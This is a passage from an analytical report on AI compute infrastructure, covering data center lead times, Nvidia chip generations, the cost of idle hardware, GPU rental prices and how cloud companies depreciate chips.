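| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
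| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

As investment grows 10,000-fold, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows by about 4.5 years, or slightly over a year per tenfold increase. This estimate is rough. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only "4 months instead of 8 months", and even 8 months is less than its headline figure of a year.

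A longer lead time reduces growth because each tenfold increase takes longer to reach. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. Adding one year makes that tenfold every 3.9 years, or 1.8-fold a year. By this simple calculation, OpenAI's compute would grow from $15 billion to $1 trillion by about 2032 instead of 2030. Epoch AI itself projects 2035, apparently because it lets the delays accumulate as investors wait for the results of each round before paying for the next.

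Growth in the largest systems has not slowed so far. Pilz and colleagues provide a baseline for 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI's later analyses cover the largest single data center, by compute and by power.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputer | 2019 to 2025 | 9 months |
| Power of the leading AI supercomputer | 2019 to 2025 | 12 months |
| Compute of the largest data center | August 2024 to June 2026 | 7 months |
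| Power of the largest data center | Mid-2024 to September 2026 | 10 months |

These figures do not prove that growth has sped up. A data center may hold several separate clusters, so it is not equivalent to a supercomputer. The compute trend is also based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates at random within the likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, around a central estimate of 3.3-fold. The older rate of about 2.5-fold is within that range.

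Power is a fairer test of lead times than compute, because builders have to provide land, cooling and electricity for each megawatt, however fast the chips are. Any growth in compute beyond the growth in power comes from better chips. The two measures can rank sites differently. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus first by power in early November, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, before Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 already had more compute, because its Nvidia chips perform more operations per watt than Amazon's Trainium2.

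Steady growth in power does not disprove the hypothesis, for the same reason that steady growth hides the lag in capex data. With a doubling time of 10 months, the largest site's power grows tenfold in 33 months. If lead times lengthened by 12 months over that increase, the size of the projects developers were starting must have grown tenfold in only 21 months. That is fast but possible in a boom, so the hypothesis can only be tested with lead times for individual projects.

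The two Colossus sites allow a comparison within one company. xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI's early timeline implies that work on Colossus 2 started around February 2025. Its first phase of about 280,000 H100e was running by October, roughly 8 months later, and the site reached about 1.1 million H100e around July 2026, after 16 or 17 months. Reaching about eleven times the compute of Colossus 1's first phase took about a year longer, close to Epoch AI's prediction.

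Comparisons between companies suggest the opposite. The first building at Abilene took a year less to open than the first at Google's Omaha site, although it has much more compute. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to have a lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026 it projected that Hyperion would be the world's largest data center in January 2028. The site had no running capacity about three years before that date. Differences between builders seem to matter at least as much as size, and large sites can open in phases.

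Epoch AI meant its hypothesis to apply mainly to an AI developer's total compute. OpenAI's power capacity grew almost tenfold over 2024 and 2025 without slowing. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's compute will more than triple again.

This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it is a weaker test of lead times than it seems, because OpenAI rents its compute and can take over capacity that a cloud company started building before OpenAI asked for it. Renting saves less time as a developer's needs approach the size of the whole market, because someone then has to build new sites and chip factories to meet them.

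A clearer test of whether lead times have grown longer is due in 2027. In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that no data center would have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected two much larger sites to follow: QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Hyperion, with 3.7 million. If both open on time, the record for compute at a single site will have grown 3.4-fold in the 18 months from July 2026, doubling about every 10 months instead of every 7. A year without a new record could be chance, because each record depends on a single site. If these two sites are also late, longer lead times will become the more likely explanation.

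### How forecasts include the lag

The simplest compute forecasts count chips as available as soon as they are produced. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, adds up yearly chip production to get the world's available compute, with no separate step for installation. Its total grows 2.25-fold a year and reaches 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. With a one-quarter lag, about 82 million H100e would be running on that date, and with a two-quarter lag, about 67 million.

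Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, halfway between Epoch AI's later estimates of 20 million sold and 16 million running.

Epoch AI allows for a fixed lag of one quarter when it estimates how much of the world's compute its site database covers. It divided the 5.2 million H100e running at those sites on 31 March 2026 by the 20.2 million that vendors had sold by the end of December, and got 26%. If the true lag were two quarters, the divisor would be sales up to the end of September, about 16 million H100e, and the coverage would be about 32%.

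Forecasts that start from spending need a longer lag than forecasts that start from chip sales. Whitfill and colleagues use projected compute spending with no lag, while Epoch AI's 2025 projection uses a lag that grows with the size of the investment. A forecaster can also simulate many possible lags, as Epoch AI does for Google and Meta, and report a range. If the stock of compute triples every year, lengthening the lag from half a quarter to two quarters lowers the share that is running from 87% to 58%.

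## What newer chip generations cost hardware that is waiting

A chip in storage keeps its speed but loses value, because newer chips do the same work for less money and less electricity. How much it loses depends on how quickly chips improve and on whether money or power limits the owner. When chips in operation are scarce, rents can rise even as the hardware ages. An old chip is then easier to sell, but its owner gives up more rent by leaving it idle.

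### Nvidia's generations and their gains

The table compares peak 8-bit compute per dollar and per watt, with Hopper set to 1.

| Generation | First shipped | Compute per dollar | Compute per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Late 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| Blackwell (B200) | Late 2024 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | Mid-2025 | About 1.5 | About 1.6 |
| Rubin | August to October 2026 | About 3.4 | About 3.8 |

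The first three dates come from Epoch AI, as do the prices behind the Blackwell figures. In 2025 a new H100 cost about $25,600. A Blackwell GPU cost about $37,200 and had 2.5 times the peak speed, so the gain per dollar was

2.5 × 25,600 ÷ 37,200 ≈ 1.7.

An H100 needs roughly 1,500 watts of IT power, counting its share of the server and the network. A Blackwell GPU needs about 2,090 watts and delivers about 1.8 times as much compute per watt.

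Blackwell Ultra costs 10% to 20% more than Blackwell, mainly because it has about 100 GB more memory. Its peak 8-bit speed is about the same, so it looks worse when measured in H100-equivalents per dollar. That measure doesn't count the extra memory, which large models often need.

The Rubin figures are the least certain. Nvidia advertises 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for training in 4-bit arithmetic, and the table assumes the same gain in 8-bit arithmetic. For price and power, the table follows *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), which assumes $80,500 per GPU, including its share of the server, and 3,000 watts. The comparable figures for Blackwell are about $46,500 and 1,830 watts. Rubin therefore provides about 2.0 times as much compute per dollar as Blackwell and 2.1 times as much per watt.

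Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, had shipped. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists racks already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but notes that Nvidia gave no shipment count or average price. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. At $80,500 each, that would pay for about 250,000 GPUs.

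Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

Google and Amazon also release new chips about once a year. Google made its TPU v6e generally available in December 2024 and its v7 in November 2025. Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later.

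### The fall in replacement value

One way to measure the cost of a wait is to ask what the same compute would cost if the owner bought it on the day of installation. If performance per dollar improves at a yearly rate r, then

replacement value after t years = price paid ÷ (1 + r)^t.

Epoch AI finds that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, an idle chip loses 6% of its replacement value in three months, 12% in six months and 23% in a year. For the $59 billion of chips probably sold but not yet running at the end of 2025, each further quarter of waiting would cost about $3.7 billion.

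Progress comes in steps, not smoothly as the formula assumes. The price of a new H100 fell only 17% between 2023 and 2025, from about $30,700 to $25,600. But by 2025 a buyer could get the same peak compute from Blackwell for about $14,900, which is 51% below the 2023 price. The formula predicts a 41% drop over two years. A chip that waits six months may lose very little value if no new generation launches in that time, but it can lose much more than 12% if one does.

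The rate r also includes changes in chip prices. If expensive memory pushes up the price of new chips, r falls, and chips already in storage lose value more slowly. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 fiscal year.

### Months of service lost

The other way to count the loss is from a fixed retirement date. If a company plans to replace a chip five years after buying it, a six-month wait removes 10% of the chip's time in service and a one-year wait removes 20%. If the company instead keeps the chip for five years after switching it on, the wait delays that time but doesn't shorten it.

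A chip loses replacement value whether it is running or idle, so waiting costs its owner only the rent the chip would have earned. Adding the two percentages, which gives 43% for a one-year wait, would therefore overstate the loss.

Suppose a chip costs $37,200, earns exactly that much over five years after running costs, and then has no value. If its rent falls 23% a year, in line with its replacement value, it earns about $11,800 in the first year and $25,400 over the other four. An owner who leaves it idle for the first year loses $11,800, or 32% of the price. The chip is also worth $11,800 less at the end of that year, but this is the same loss, because the chip's value is the rent it can still earn.

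| Wait | Fall in replacement value | Share of five-year service lost | Combined loss with a fixed retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 5% | 9% |
| 6 months | 12% | 10% | 17% |
| 12 months | 23% | 20% | 32% |

The combined loss is larger than the share of months lost because the missing months come at the start, when rents are highest. With w for the wait and N for the years from purchase to retirement, it is

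(1 − (1 + r)^(−w)) ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−N)).

Actual losses can be much larger than this. Storing a GB200 for three months in 2025 meant losing $7,200 of rent, about three times the fall in its replacement value. Part of the difference would have paid for electricity, the data hall and the rest of the server, but scarcity also raised the rent.

### When power is the limit

If a company has enough money for new chips but not enough electricity to run them, performance per watt matters more than performance per dollar, because each old chip takes up power that a newer one would use more efficiently.

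Take a hall with 100 MW of IT power. Filled with H100s, it would hold about 67,000 H100e. With GB200s it would hold 121,000, and with Rubin about 254,000. If the hall opens late and the owner fills it with GB200s from storage, it provides less than half the compute it could have had with Rubin. The share lost is

1 − (old compute per watt ÷ new compute per watt) = 1 − (1 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 52%.

This overstates the financial loss, because the owner has already paid for the GB200s and would have to buy the Rubins. At Lee and Greenbaum's price, Rubin servers cost about $27 million per megawatt, or $5.4 million a year over five years. If Blackwell servers earn R million dollars per megawatt each year, Rubin servers would earn 2.1 × R at the same price per unit of compute. Replacing the Blackwells pays if

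1.1 × R > 5.4, or R > 4.9.

Current contracts pay much more than that. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding It Up* that five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt each year. At those rents, an owner short of power should want Rubin even with GB200s already in storage. If the price of compute halved, the contracts at the low end would no longer justify the change. The calculation leaves out interest, the cost of refitting the hall, and the proceeds from selling the GB200s to a company with spare power. Including those proceeds would strengthen the case for replacing the GB200s.

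### What rents and resale prices show

Rental prices at first fell faster than the replacement formula predicts. An H100 rented for up to about $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage and around $2 in 2025, a drop of about 75%. OpenAI's spending for late 2025 implies a similar price, about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Better chips explain part of the fall, but much of it came from the end of the shortage.

The trend then reversed. Epoch AI found that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the tight supply. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item based on data from the research firm Silicon Data, reports that the spot rent of a B200, one of the newest chips, rose 28% between May and November 2026. Rents for the older H100 and A100 rose less. B200 prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts,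 which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease.

A 30% rent increase cancels out a year of 30% improvement in performance per dollar. Cheaper compute from a newer chip lowers the rent of an older one only if customers can get the newer chip. Rubin accounted for less than a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue in the platform's first quarter, so most customers still had to use older hardware.

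Different price indexes give very different levels, and mixing them can create a false trend.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Rent per hour | Source and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | B200 | $5.52 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early September | B200 | $6.38 | Ornn |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Index of transactions |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| Early December | B200 | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis |
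| Early December | B200 | $8.92 | Ornn |

The H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% above the transaction price in the same week, a difference as large as the whole rise in early 2026. The B200 prices come from Sizov's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. SemiAnalysis and the data company Ornn both report an increase over three months, one of 20% and the other of 40%.

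Resale prices are harder to find than rents. While new H100s are available, a used one is unlikely to sell for more than a new one, and the price of a new one fell 17% between 2023 and 2025. Rents suggest that used H100s still had considerable value in late 2026. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented all year brings in about $24,000 before running costs, close to the price of a new one in 2025.

Long rental contracts are a better test, because their prices include a forecast of how fast the chips will age. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares the hourly prices of five-year and one-month contracts. The table adds the price implied for the last two years of the five-year contract and the replacement formula's prediction.

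| Chip | Five-year price as a share of the one-month price | Implied price in years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 54% | 43% |
| Formula with 30% yearly improvement | 56% | 35% |

The market forecast for the B200 is close to the formula's result. The A100 is the clear exception, although its generation will be more than eleven years old when such a contract ends. It has already lost most of the value it was going to lose, and it still suits some work. Ornn calculates that an A100 produces output from one efficient open model for $0.12 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.27 for an H100, though the comparison combines tests from different server setups. The share of A100 capacity rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, even as providers listed 13% more of it.

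The close match for the B200 is weaker evidence than it looks because Ornn's long-term prices are its analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them. The one-month price also includes a scarcity premium, so part of the discount on long contracts reflects an expected end to the shortage. Cape Fear Advisors finds an even steeper discount, with contracts of three to six months paying about $40 million per megawatt a year, at least twice as much as five-year contracts.

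Lee and Greenbaum note that rents for A100s and H100s are high enough to suggest useful lives of five to more than six years. They add that these rents may only reflect the current shortage of capacity.

Signs of a weaker market appeared in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to offload capacity.

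The price indexes did not yet show a lasting fall. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that on-demand prices had dipped once, after new US limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The head of a small cloud company estimated that the limits might return about 1 GW of capacity to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. SpaceX's reduced price was still above Ornn's average for the B200, so the cut may have corrected an unusually high price.

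Falling prices for AI output would not answer the question either. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions that year. More efficient models and software can make tokens cheaper while chips remain scarce.

### The cost of a year's delay

A delay costs more than the aging of the chips, because the whole site earns nothing until it opens. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, models a 100 MW data center in the United States and estimates that opening it a year late costs $543 million, about 5.5% of the roughly $10 billion it would be worth over its life.

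| Delay | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million |
| 6 months | $353 million |
| 12 months | $543 million |
| 18 months | $877 million |

In the model, a large cloud company builds on empty land, installs GB200 racks and pays from its own cash flow. The site runs for twelve years and has some value left at the end. The figures are averages of two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own power plant.

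At full capacity, such a site would earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. The estimated loss is less than a quarter of that because the delay mostly postpones revenue, along with some costs. The loss is still larger than the modeled $441 million effect of doubling electricity prices, so a company should be willing to pay a lot to get power sooner.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the model's trends are more reliable than any single figure. The losses rise unevenly: the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six add only $190 million, and the six after that add $334 million. Dividing the yearly figure by twelve therefore poorly estimates the monthly loss from a short delay.

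The model may also understate the loss at a site where the chips have already arrived. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips usually come at the end of construction, so a delayed project may have little money tied up in them. At Epoch AI's price of $26 million per megawatt, the servers for this site would cost $2.6 billion and lose about $600 million of replacement value in a year. Adding that to the $543 million would again double-count some of the lost service. The owner's extra loss is what it could have saved by ordering later, including interest.

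Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the risk of idle chips to grow as companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates. Their dollar figure doesn't include the customers an AI developer may lose to competitors if getting its compute late leads it to release weaker models.

### Installing now or waiting for the next generation

A company with a finished hall can fill it with current chips or leave it empty until the next generation arrives. If it can later sell the current chips or move them to another hall, it should install now when

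rent earned during the wait − running costs > fall in the value of the servers during the wait.

One megawatt of Blackwell servers costs $26 million and loses about $6 million in value over a year. Even the lowest five-year contract in Cape Fear Advisors' figures pays $9.7 million a year, so installing the servers now is usually better than waiting.

The answer can change if power is scarce everywhere and nobody can use the old servers after the swap. The company then has to recover the full $26 million before the new chips arrive. With a one-year wait, short-term contracts at $40 million a year would cover the cost, but a five-year contract at a typical rate would not. Waiting makes the most sense when the next generation is only weeks away and the company has a confirmed place in the queue.

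Faster installation reduces the value that hardware loses while waiting. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell, whose racks overheated. Both generations use racks of 72 GPUs, which probably helped.

Changes in rack design create a different risk for sites under construction. A GB200 rack needs about 132 kilowatts (at 1,830 watts per GPU). A Rubin rack needs 216 kilowatts (at 3,000 watts per GPU), or 64% more in the same space. Nvidia said in 2025 that its Rubin Ultra racks would need about 600 kilowatts. A site can have enough total power for the new racks but lack the cables, pipes and pumps to supply each one.

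Lee and Greenbaum report that data centers designed less than two years ago may already have too little power and cooling for the next generation of chips. Construction often takes longer than a year, so a data center designed around today's rack may open after Nvidia has released a new one. The owner can then rebuild parts of the site, as at Denton, or keep the original design and install older chips.

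Under the second choice, a hall that can only take GB200 racks would still find customers at 2026 rents, but it would fall further behind with each generation it cannot house. Builders can reduce this risk by leaving room for larger cables and pipes and by postponing the final fit-out until they know which racks will arrive. But extra capacity costs money. Lee and Greenbaum put next-generation AI data centers at $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, excluding chips, compared with about $10 million for traditional cloud sites.

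## How depreciation accounts treat chips that are not yet running

Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. A company records no depreciation on a chip until the chip is in service, even though a stored chip loses value as newer ones arrive. Company profits therefore do not show the cost of the delay. But the date when the charge rises gives outsiders some evidence of when equipment entered service.

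### When depreciation starts

Under the international standard, IAS 16, depreciation begins when an asset is in the place and condition it needs to work as management intends. US companies apply much the same test under ASC 360. Alphabet, for example, starts depreciation once an asset is ready for its intended use, and it counts servers still in assembly as not yet in service. Under either standard, depreciation does not start while a chip is in a warehouse, but it does start once the chip is in a finished, working rack, even if no customer is using it.

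A growing share of company assets is not yet in service. Alphabet (2026) reported $122.8 billion of such assets at the end of June 2026, or 29% of its property and equipment before depreciation. The share was 20% at the end of 2024, based on figures from edgar.tools (2026), a site that republishes company filings. Meta's share rose from 16% to 22% during 2025. Rapid growth in spending raises this share even if each asset takes no longer to enter service than before.

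The book value of an asset that is not yet in use can rise, because companies add interest on construction spending to the asset's cost. Alphabet added $628 million of interest this way in the first half of 2026, up from $171 million a year earlier.

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips, installs them after nine months and depreciates them evenly over five years. The table compares their book value with a replacement value that falls from the purchase date, assuming performance per dollar improves by 30% a year.

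| Time since purchase | Book value | Replacement value | Book value minus replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $0 |
| 9 months (installation) | $1,000 million | $821 million | $179 million |
| 21 months | $800 million | $632 million | $168 million |
| 33 months | $600 million | $486 million | $114 million |
| 45 months | $400 million | $374 million | $26 million |
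| 57 months | $200 million | $288 million | −$88 million |
| 69 months | $0 | $221 million | −$221 million |

If the company had installed the chips at once, their book value would never have exceeded their replacement value by more than $31 million. Most of the $179 million difference at installation therefore comes from the wait, which postponed $150 million of depreciation. If the company replaces the chips five years after buying them, that $150 million will still be on its books, and it will have to speed up the depreciation, sell the chips for at least that much or record a loss.

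### When a company must write chips down

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that a US company writes equipment down to its market value only if the book value exceeds the total cash, without discounting, that the company expects from using and eventually selling the equipment. A fall in market value alone therefore does not force a write-down.

Suppose the company in the example expects the chips to bring in $210 million a year for five years, after running costs. The total of $1,050 million exceeds the book value of $1,000 million, so a US company records no loss, although the chips are worth only $821 million at installation. If the expected total dropped to $990 million, the company would have to record the full loss of $179 million at once.

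International rules can require a write-down sooner because they discount future cash. Discounted at 10% a year, the same $210 million a year is worth about $796 million. The company would write the chips down to the higher of that value and what it could sell them for, so here it would use the sale value of about $821 million.

US companies test assets for impairment only when something suggests that they may not recover an asset's cost, and they usually test groups of assets together. Income from the rest of a data center can therefore prevent a write-down of the chips stored for it. Chip rents were so high in late 2026 that few stored chips would have failed the test.

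The rule also depends on who is storing the chips. A server maker must write its inventory down as soon as the expected sale price, less selling costs, falls below cost. The same delay can therefore cause a loss at a server maker but none at a cloud company.

### Useful lives at six companies

Useful life is a company's own estimate of how long it will use an asset. Between 2020 and 2025, most of the large cloud companies raised their estimate for servers from three or four years to about six. Their estimates generally cover AI chips and ordinary servers together.

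| Company | Server life at the end of 2025 | Changes taking effect since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | 5 to 6 years in January 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | None (4 to 6 years in July 2022, the start of its 2023 fiscal year) |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 4 to 6 years in January 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | 5 to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
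| Oracle | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in June 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in January 2023 |

The Amazon entries come from edgar.tools, and those for Microsoft and Alphabet match a year-by-year comparison in theCUBE Research's *AI, Server Depreciation, and the 6-Year CPU/GPU Lifespan*. Microsoft attributed its extension to better technology and to software that made its servers more efficient to operate. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle said little beyond that they had completed an assessment.

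Amazon's cut is the only one in the table. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI, and put the effect at $1.4 billion of extra depreciation in 2025. Meta extended its server life at the same time, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

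The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet questioned how adding six months to useful lives could save Meta so much more than a 12-month cut cost Amazon. One reason is that Amazon's change covered only some of its equipment. Another is that a company applies a new useful life only from the date of the change, spreading the remaining book value over the remaining years. A server halfway through a five-year life has 2.5 years left, so six more months reduce its yearly charge by a sixth, compared with an eleventh for a new server.

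These fractions roughly explain Meta's figure. Its servers and network assets averaged about $83 billion at cost during 2025, based on edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). Depreciating them over five years would cost about $16.6 billion a year, and cutting that by an eleventh to a sixth saves $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. The reported saving is slightly above this range, probably because the annual charge falls by more than a sixth for servers past the halfway point of their five-year life.

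### Are five or six years too long?

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that cloud companies were inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Parameter, a financial news site, reports that he expected this to inflate Meta's 2028 earnings by 21% and Oracle's by 27%. He had also disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

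Burry's estimate is plausible in size if chips last only three years. Shortening the assumed life from six years to three raises the yearly depreciation charge from 17% to 33% of cost, so understating depreciation by $176 billion over three years, or $59 billion a year, would require about $350 billion of equipment. Alphabet and Meta alone owned about $220 billion of servers and network equipment at the end of 2025, though some of it was ordinary servers, whose lifespans are less disputed. If chips last four years, the same understatement would require about $700 billion of equipment.

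Burry based the shorter life on Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. But an older chip still works after a better one is released, and its owner can keep renting it out while the income covers its running costs. Nvidia sent analysts a memo rejecting Burry's argument. Its main reply on depreciation, according to Dubach's personal blog, was that A100 chips released in 2020 were still in heavy use. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reports that Burry stood by his analysis. Nvidia has an interest in the answer because customers will pay more for chips they expect to use longer.

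The cloud companies also defend their estimates. Andy Jassy told Amazon shareholders in 2026 that chips, servers and networking equipment last five to six years. In November 2026, Satya Nadella said that better software could keep old hardware productive for longer.

Some critics use a different definition of a chip's life, described in Fortune (2026), in which an asset is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its purchase cost and the return that investors require. This is a good test of whether the purchase was worthwhile, but a poor guide to when the owner will stop using the chip, because the purchase cost is already spent. Rajgopal also separates these questions, and argues that an old chip's continued operation doesn't prove that the depreciation is right or that the investment pays.

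Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, considers the companies' estimates reasonable. He argues that the same chip can have different useful lives at companies with different replacement plans, and that depreciation should leave out whatever a company expects to recover by selling the chip. On this reasoning, a company that sells its chips after three years for their replacement value, about 46% of the original price, should charge 18% of the cost a year, and a company that scraps them after six years should charge 17%. The difference becomes large only if three-year-old chips are nearly worthless, as Burry's argument implies.

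Charging the same amount every year may be a bigger problem than the length of the useful life. If chips improve by 30% a year, a chip loses 23% of its original replacement value in its first year but only 6% in its sixth, while a six-year schedule charges 17% every year. In a fast-growing fleet, most chips are in their first years, so total depreciation is too low even if every chip stays in use for six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) similarly concludes that current profits look too good but that six years is not too long.

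### How long old chips stay in use

Cloud companies have kept older Nvidia chips available for longer than six years. Zeoli lists the dates when they withdrew three models.

| Chip | Withdrawn by | Age of the model |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure | About 7 years |
| V100 | Microsoft Azure, September 2025 | 8 years |
| P100 | Google Cloud, September 2026 | 9 years |

These ages count from each model's launch, so a V100 bought three years after launch would have been only five years old when Azure withdrew it. A chip can also be available to rent but have no customer. The A100's 90% rental rate in September 2026, six years after its release, is better evidence of paid use, though a general shortage of chips contributed to that rate.

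Physical failure rarely ends a chip's life. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, where problems with GPUs and their memory interrupted work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. At the Delta cluster, run by a US supercomputing center, technicians replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is imprecise because it is based on just two replaced cards, but the true rate would have to be far higher for breakdowns to justify a three-year life.

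Obsolescence is harder to judge from past chips. The K80, P100 and V100 came out when Nvidia released new data center generations less often and power was easier to get. If power becomes the main limit, replacing a working chip after three or four years can be profitable. The first H100s reached that age in 2026 but still rented for about $24,000 a year. A longer test won't be possible until supply catches up with demand.

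### What chip life does to total spending

Lee and Greenbaum estimate that AI infrastructure will cost about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. They find that the total depends more on chip life than on any other assumption they examined, and that plausible changes in chip life can move it by hundreds of billions of dollars. For example, keeping $1 trillion of chips up to date costs $250 billion a year if each chip lasts four years, but $167 billion if each lasts six. Over six years, the difference is $500 billion.

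Depreciation accounts treat delays in bringing compute online mainly as a matter of timing, which in their base case does not change how much companies eventually build. That is right if each chip works for its full life after installation. But if a company retires chips five years after buying them, a nine-month wait cuts their time in service to 4.25 years, so keeping the same capacity running requires about 18% more spending on chips over the long run.

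### Estimating the lag from depreciation

Depreciation rises when new assets enter service, so an analyst can estimate the lag by comparing the rise with earlier capex. Alphabet's depreciation rose from $15.3 billion in 2024 to $21.1 billion in 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of Alphabet Inc. from 31 Dec 2021 to 31 Dec 2025*. Its capex was $32.3 billion in 2023, $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025.

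The first step is to convert the rise in depreciation into the value of new assets. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, and Alphabet depreciates them over six years. If the rest lasts 25 years on average, each dollar of new assets adds

0.60 ÷ 6 + 0.40 ÷ 25 = $0.116

to yearly depreciation. A rise of $5.8 billion therefore represents about $50 billion of assets.

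An asset that enters service in the middle of a year has half a year's depreciation in that year and a full charge in the next. The 2025 increase therefore reflects half of the assets that entered service in 2024 and half of those that entered service in 2025. With no lag, that would be half of the capex from each year, or $72 billion. With a one-year lag, it would be half of the capex from 2023 and half from 2024, or $42 billion. The $50 billion estimate lies between the two:

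lag ≈ (72 − 50) ÷ (72 − 42) ≈ 0.73 years, or about nine months.

This fits the earlier estimate that the average dollar is spent 7 to 10 months before what it buys starts operating, but modest changes in the assumptions have a large effect.

| Assumption | New assets in service | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $50 billion | 9 months |
| Buildings last 15 years | $46 billion | 11 months |
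| Buildings last 40 years | $53 billion | 8 months |
| Servers are 50% of new assets | $56 billion | 6 months |
| $1 billion of yearly depreciation on old assets ended | $59 billion | 5 months |

Alphabet's $122.8 billion balance of assets not yet in service allows a second estimate. The balance equals almost 11 months of its most recent capex, which implies a wait of that length. But the balance probably includes much of the $5.1 billion of property that Alphabet acquired when it bought Intersect, an energy developer, in March 2026. It also includes equipment that Alphabet had received but not paid for, and Alphabet's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by $7.3 billion in six months. Removing both amounts lowers the estimate to about nine months. Like the depreciation estimate, this one covers buildings as well as chips.

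Several other things can change depreciation without any change in the lag:

- A new useful life changes the charge on assets already in service. Microsoft's longer building lives, for example, reduce its depreciation from July 2026.
- Early retirement adds a temporary charge. Cooper notes that Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related costs for equipment it decided to retire early.
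- A planned sale can stop depreciation on working assets, as happened when Alphabet agreed to give up control of its internet provider, GFiber.
- Operating leases keep rented buildings out of depreciation.
- Higher component prices raise future depreciation without adding compute.

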